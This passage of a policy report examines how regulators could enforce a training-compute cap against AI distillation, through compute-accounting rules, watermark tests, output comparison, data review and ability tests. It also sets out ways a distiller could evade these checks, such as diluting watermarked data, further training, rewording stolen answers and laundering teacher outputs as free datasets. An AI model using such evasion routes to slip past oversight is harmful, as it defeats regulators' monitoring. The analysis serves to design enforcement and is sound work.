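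Such a teacher would be no better than today's 10^25 FLOP model, and permitted models would have improved too. It would pose a new threat only if the authorities had lowered the cap to keep permitted models at a fixed level of capability. They would then be prohibiting runs they could no longer find. Limits on research into training methods would therefore help detection as well as the cap itself. Baker and colleagues think no one can prevent violations indefinitely and societies will probably need other defenses eventually. They mention limits on chip production, and perhaps on costly experiments with algorithms, only as an expensive way to gain time.

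Governments have sometimes left activities out of a treaty because they could not detect them, as when the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty permitted underground nuclear tests. Raising the training cap to 10^25 FLOP would make it easier to verify, but it would also legalize the teachers that the lower cap is meant to prevent. The lower cap still deters anyone who fears being exposed by a whistleblower or a missing chip. Members should plan for the possibility that a determined government has one secret teacher trained with about 10^25 FLOP, and concentrate their searches on clusters of a few hundred to a few thousand chips.

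## Can a regulator trace a teacher from its student?

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight teacher, and a secret one trained with 10^25 FLOP might escape every search. A regulator can still try to control the students, since a student must be available somewhere for people to use it. To do so, the regulator needs a rule that makes a model illegal because of its teacher, and evidence of which teacher the model had.

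### Counting the teacher's compute

The simplest such rule is Aguirre's, which adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broader rule that counts everything a developer puts into a project, including the compute used to make datasets, train a teacher, and train models that the developer later discards.

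Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek reported a direct development cost of less than $6 million for V3, but V3 had learned from R1, whose cost the company did not report. They regard this kind of accounting as a loophole. If the law allowed it, developers would move as much of their work as possible into whatever the law did not count.

The example also shows how complicated a model's ancestry can be. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so V3 presumably learned from an early version of R1, and the two share much of their training. Adding their compute totals would count some operations twice. A workable rule would list every run that contributed to a model and count each once.

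Casper and colleagues make an exception for open models and datasets that a developer gets from others for free. One reason is that it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into them. The other is that everyone already has access to their capabilities. To stop developers from abusing the exception, regulators could still count anything the same developer had released within the previous six months or so.

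If applied to a training compute cap, this exception would leave out the teachers that are easiest to get. The principles also count only the compute the developer itself uses, including an estimate for any answers it buys from a closed model. That estimate seems to cover the compute for writing the answers, not for training the model that wrote them. The proposal therefore works best against a developer that distills its own model. Casper and colleagues did not write it for any particular law, and a cap would need a stricter version.

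### What existing rules count

The EU's AI Act already bases some duties on training compute. The European Commission treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and the act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10^25. The act counts the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. One of its recitals extends this to methods for improving a model before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Before the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos concluded that the act did not address distillation.

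The guidelines appear to fill that gap. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a distilled model's total includes the compute of the original model, "not just the compute power used in the distillation". A smaller variant of a general-purpose model is therefore general-purpose too. The rule clearly covers a company that shrinks its own model, but it is less clear how it applies to a company that trains a separate model on answers from a competitor's model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists synthetic data generation among the compute that counts toward a model's total. If that were the only item that applied, the student's total would include the compute used to generate the answers but not the compute used to train the teacher.

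*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asks for even this smaller item to be removed, arguing that the compute spent on synthetic data is a poor measure of how much of the data ends up in training. That is true, but a distiller who discards three of every four answers does so to get better training data, so the compute spent on the discarded answers is part of the compute used to produce that data.

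The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who modify someone else's model take on a provider's obligations only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred times MIRI's limit for post-training. However, the Commission's limit determines who has to document a model, while MIRI's determines what is illegal.

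In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published advice on counting compute. As Casper and colleagues summarize it, the Forum would count only end-to-end training, leave out repeated calculations and abandoned branches of development, and let the method depend on the context. Read literally, that would exclude the compute used to train a separate teacher, although the summary contains no specific rule for teachers.

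New York included distillation in its frontier AI law, then removed it. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. The second, in the text published by the New York State Senate, covered a model produced "by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model". According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the second definition applied only if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. It also required the student to be smaller than its teacher, with similar or equivalent capabilities.

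Those conditions would have excluded most of the students that matter here. All the steps in the earlier cost example fit on 16 H100s, which cost a tenth of $5 million to buy. The definition would also have missed a student as large as its teacher, or one that learned only some of the teacher's skills.

The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that it drops the distillation clause and adopts California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". A student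 with its own parameters isn't a modified version of its teacher, so its total excludes the teacher's compute but includes that of any existing base model the student started from.

### One student under each rule

Suppose the 8-billion-parameter student from the earlier example learns from Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight teacher that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Training the student takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating 10 billion tokens of answers with the teacher takes 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The table compares the compute under each way of counting with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, although the laws set other thresholds.

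The last row is a proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos to lower the threshold about tenfold for any distilled model. Alternatively, they suggest regulating every student whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher.

| Way of counting | What it includes | Student's total (FLOP) | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Training of student and teacher | 3.9 × 10^25 | No |
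| Commission guidelines, according to Technology's Legal Edge | The same, if the student counts as a variant of the teacher | 3.9 × 10^25 | No |
| Casper and colleagues | Student's training and the writing of answers | 7.3 × 10^23 | Yes |
| RAISE Act as enacted | Student's first run and later modifications | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, lower threshold | Student's training, against a cap of 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 | No |

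Under Aguirre's rule, a student of an above-cap teacher exceeds the cap whatever the size of its own run. A student a tenth as large would also be about 38 times over the cap, and so would one that learned from only a hundred of the teacher's answers. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's thus amounts to a ban on using above-cap teachers, and a treaty could simply state that ban.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's also has an effect when every teacher is legal. A teacher and a student that each took 6 × 10^23 FLOP would together exceed the cap. Ten specialists and their student, each trained at the cap, would total 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule would therefore close the routes through pooled teachers and chained runs. It would also prevent a company from shrinking its own legal model if that model had used most of the allowance.

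The lower threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos propose has the practical advantage that a regulator would only have to establish that distillation took place, not which model was the teacher. But the same limit would apply whether the teacher was a weak, legal model or the strongest model in the world.

### Students of students, and text from the web

The original RAISE Act covered only one generation of distillation. Its clause required the teacher to be a frontier model "as defined in paragraph (a)", meaning one that had itself passed the compute threshold. A developer could have avoided the clause by distilling such a model into an intermediate student, then using that student to teach the model it wanted to sell.

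A rule that follows the whole line of descent would stop this, but it would apply to a great many models. Any model that learned from one of R1's six published students would have R1's compute counted toward its own, and so would that model's students. After a few generations, few developers could prove that their models had no forbidden ancestor.

Given the cap's purpose, a regulator could stop tracing at an intermediate student that tests show is no better than models trained within the rules. Its answers can't take anyone above the ceiling, so the original teacher's compute need not count toward the intermediate student's own students. Several intermediate students with different skills might still do more together than any one of them, so the tests would have to cover them as a group.

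Ordinary web text raises a similar problem, because AI models now write much of what people publish online. If one token in a thousand in a 15-trillion-token collection came from above-cap models, that would be 15 billion tokens, more than in the example of deliberate distillation. These tokens would be less useful than answers a distiller had requested and checked, but a strict rule would treat both the same way and could make nearly every new language model illegal.

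The exception for free datasets would protect developers who download web text, but it would also let a distiller publish a teacher's answers under a false name and then download them as a free dataset. The six-month rule wouldn't help unless someone could link the publication to the download. A better rule would forbid developers from knowingly collecting an above-cap model's answers for training, and require them to remove text that carries a label or a known watermark. Prosecutors would then need evidence of intent, such as the prompts sent to the teacher.

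### Watermarks that survive into the student

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. A service that watermarks its text replaces the random choice with one calculated from a secret key and the last few tokens. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can detect that the choices follow it. A student trained on enough watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the same choices.

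Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test for this preference at Meta. The examiner needs only the student's answers, not its weights, and proceeds as follows:

1. The examiner chooses a subject, such as mathematics, and puts 1,900 questions to the suspected student.
2. The teacher answers 512 other questions many times over, once with its real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys that nobody used before.
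3. A small separate model reads each set of answers. For each set, the examiner calculates how that model's parameters would have to change to make the answers more probable. The result is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.
4. The examiner removes the directions that 43 unrelated models have in common, since these reflect the subject and general writing style.
5. The examiner ranks all 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the student's.

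If the student never learned from the marked text, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to come first. The probability of a false alarm when it does is therefore 1 in 1,000. In general, the test reports

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / (number of decoys + 1)

Chang and colleagues tried the test on 1,200 students with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it identified 79 percent of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45 percent when it depended on three. An earlier test by Sander and colleagues, which counts the tokens that the key favors, identified 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. Most of the students the new test missed had failed to learn the task, so they would have been of little use to a distiller.

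The results also suggest several ways to escape detection, such as mixing enough unmarked material into the training data. In these experiments, Chang and colleagues used the watermark with three preceding tokens and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The test did no better than chance when at most 10 percent of the training answers carried the mark, and identifying over 90 percent of the students required marks on 75 percent of the answers. A developer who had picked up a little marked text from the web would therefore also go unnoticed.

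Detection also depends on the subject of the test questions. Students that had learned mathematics from the teacher mostly went undetected when the questions were about programming or everyday conversation, so the examiner would have to guess which skills the distiller wanted from the teacher.

Further training can also hide the mark. After students trained on unrelated reasoning examples, the test detected only 1 percent of them, even with the more easily detected one-token watermark. Reinforcement learning and light compression made little difference to detection. An examiner with the student's weights and original training data could still identify 82 percent of the students that had trained further, so a treaty that gave inspectors both would make evasion harder.

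A regulator might have to test many models, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent could produce many false alarms. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone at the end of 2024. Testing 80,000 innocent models for one teacher's key would produce about 80 false alarms, and testing them for 20 teachers' keys about 1,600. A positive result would therefore justify an inspection but not a penalty. The regulator could lower the rate by using more decoys, but a rate of one in a million would require nearly a million of them, each with its own set of answers from the teacher.

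### Which teachers carry a mark

The test works only if the teacher's operator marked the answers when the teacher wrote them and later uses the key to produce answers for comparison. A license could require a facility to do both. Before sealing or deleting an old model, a provider would have to produce the comparison answers for every subject that a regulator might want to test.

Watermarking came too late for many of the answers already collected. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released from August 2026 onward. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic says Alibaba collected between May and July came from earlier models.

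Users can run an open-weight model without a watermark, because they control the software that picks the tokens and adds the mark. Older methods hide a signal in a model's weights, but that signal identifies copies of the model, not a new student trained on its text. A company in a non-participating state has no duty to mark its models' answers or share a key. A secret developer would have no reason to mark the teacher's answers, so watermarks don't help when the teacher is hardest to find.

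### Comparing outputs without a watermark

A regulator can also look for similarities that nobody added on purpose. A student may pick up its teacher's favorite phrases, its way of laying out a solution, or its unusual mistakes. The regulator can measure this by comparing the probability that the suspected teacher assigns to the student's answers with the probabilities that other models of similar ability assign to them. If the teacher's probability is much higher, the student may have learned from it.

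If the teacher's weights are public, a regulator can check for this kind of statistical fingerprint without the operator's help, because it can download the model and run it. For a closed model, the regulator would need the operator's help to get full probabilities, or could compare finished text that it gets as an ordinary customer.

The false-alarm rate is much harder to establish than for a watermark. A watermark's decoy keys come from the same random process as the real one, so a student that didn't learn from the watermarked teacher is no more likely to match the real key than a decoy. Other models can't serve as decoys in the same way, because two models may resemble each other without one having taught the other. They may have trained on the same websites, come from the same company, or learned from the same third model. A student of DeepSeek-R1 may also resemble one of R1's published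 students, which would leave the regulator unsure which was the teacher.

Chang and colleagues mention a related method, dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2021. It tests whether a suspected model shares knowledge that would come only from the victim's private training data. The method requires the data owner's participation, and Chang and colleagues give no detection rates for it. Before a court or a treaty body relied on resemblance between models, someone would have to test many models with known histories and measure how often resemblance is misleading.

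The table shows which teachers each test could identify.

| Teacher | Watermark | Comparison of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | No, users can leave the mark out | Yes, the regulator can run the model |
| Old closed model | Only for answers marked when written | Yes, while the model or enough of its answers exist |
| Licensed facility | Yes, if the license requires a mark | Yes |
| Model from a non-participating state | Not without the key | Only if the model or its answers are available |
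| Secret model | No | Only after someone finds it |

The last entry is still useful if inspectors discover a secret teacher after its training has ended, because they could compare it with suspected students and decide which ones to investigate. So they should keep a copy of the teacher, or at least many of its answers, under guard instead of destroying everything immediately.

### Reviewing data, code and methods

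Inspectors who can see a student's training data don't have to infer how it was trained from its answers. MIRI's draft gives inspectors the data and code for any run above 10^22 FLOP and allows only techniques on an approved list.

Inspectors couldn't read all the data. If a developer mixed 10 billion teacher tokens into 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, a random sample of 10,000 passages would contain only about seven from the teacher. Inspectors would do better to start with the kinds of text a distiller wants, such as worked solutions and records of agents at work. They should also require a record of where each dataset came from, which model wrote it, and which machines the model ran on. The itemized reports that Casper and colleagues recommend for compute could include this information.

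If a developer records that a permitted model wrote the answers, inspectors can check by giving that model the same prompts and seeing whether it produces similar text. If the dataset is full of correct solutions to problems that the declared teacher can almost never solve, the developer would need to explain where they came from. A distiller could disguise the style of stolen answers by having a permitted model reword them, but the solutions would still be better than the declared teacher normally produces.

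Code is less revealing, because it exposes only some kinds of distillation. A program that trains a student on a teacher's probabilities, or has the teacher grade the student's work, must connect to both models, and an inspector can see that connection. Training on the teacher's saved answers uses the same code as training on any other text, so code review would mainly push distillers toward that method.

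The approved list could name the models whose answers developers may use, rather than forbidden teachers. A developer would then have to show that its synthetic data came from a listed model. If it failed, inspectors wouldn't need to identify the real teacher, so the rule would work even against a secret teacher whose existence nobody had proved.

All of this applies only above 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could show inspectors a clean first run and then distill the model without reporting the distillation. Governments could close part of this gap by requiring a complete data record before a company sells or publishes a model, whatever the size of its last run. The European Commission already asks those who exceed its one-third limit to document their changes and the new training data. A requirement tied to release wouldn't affect a group that secretly distilled a model for its own use.

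### Testing the student's abilities instead

A regulator could also ignore the student's origin and test what the student can do. If the student is clearly more capable than permitted training can make it, the regulator could withdraw it whether its teacher was open, foreign or secret. If it isn't, its history matters much less, because the cap exists to limit ability. The regulator would no longer need separate rules for inherited compute, web text and false names.

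A regulator would find it difficult to know what permitted training can achieve. If it knew how DeepSeek's Qwen model scored on AIME after reinforcement learning alone, it would have found the distilled version's much higher score suspicious. But an honest developer who had discovered a better training method might have reached the same score. Because methods improve every year, the baseline keeps changing, and ability tests can't have a fixed false-alarm rate. An unexpectedly high score should therefore lead to a review of the training data before any penalty.

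Tests also cover only what examiners think to test. A student that learned one dangerous skill from its teacher may look ordinary on a general test. A company may hide a model's abilities, and a model that passes may gain new ones from better tools. Examiners could repeat the tests after release, but that would help little once the weights were public.

Ability tests also require a finished student model, which the developer could copy or use privately before anyone examined it. Nothing would oblige a developer who broke the other rules to submit the model. The tests are therefore most useful for models that companies offer publicly, because a regulator can buy access and run the tests without warning.
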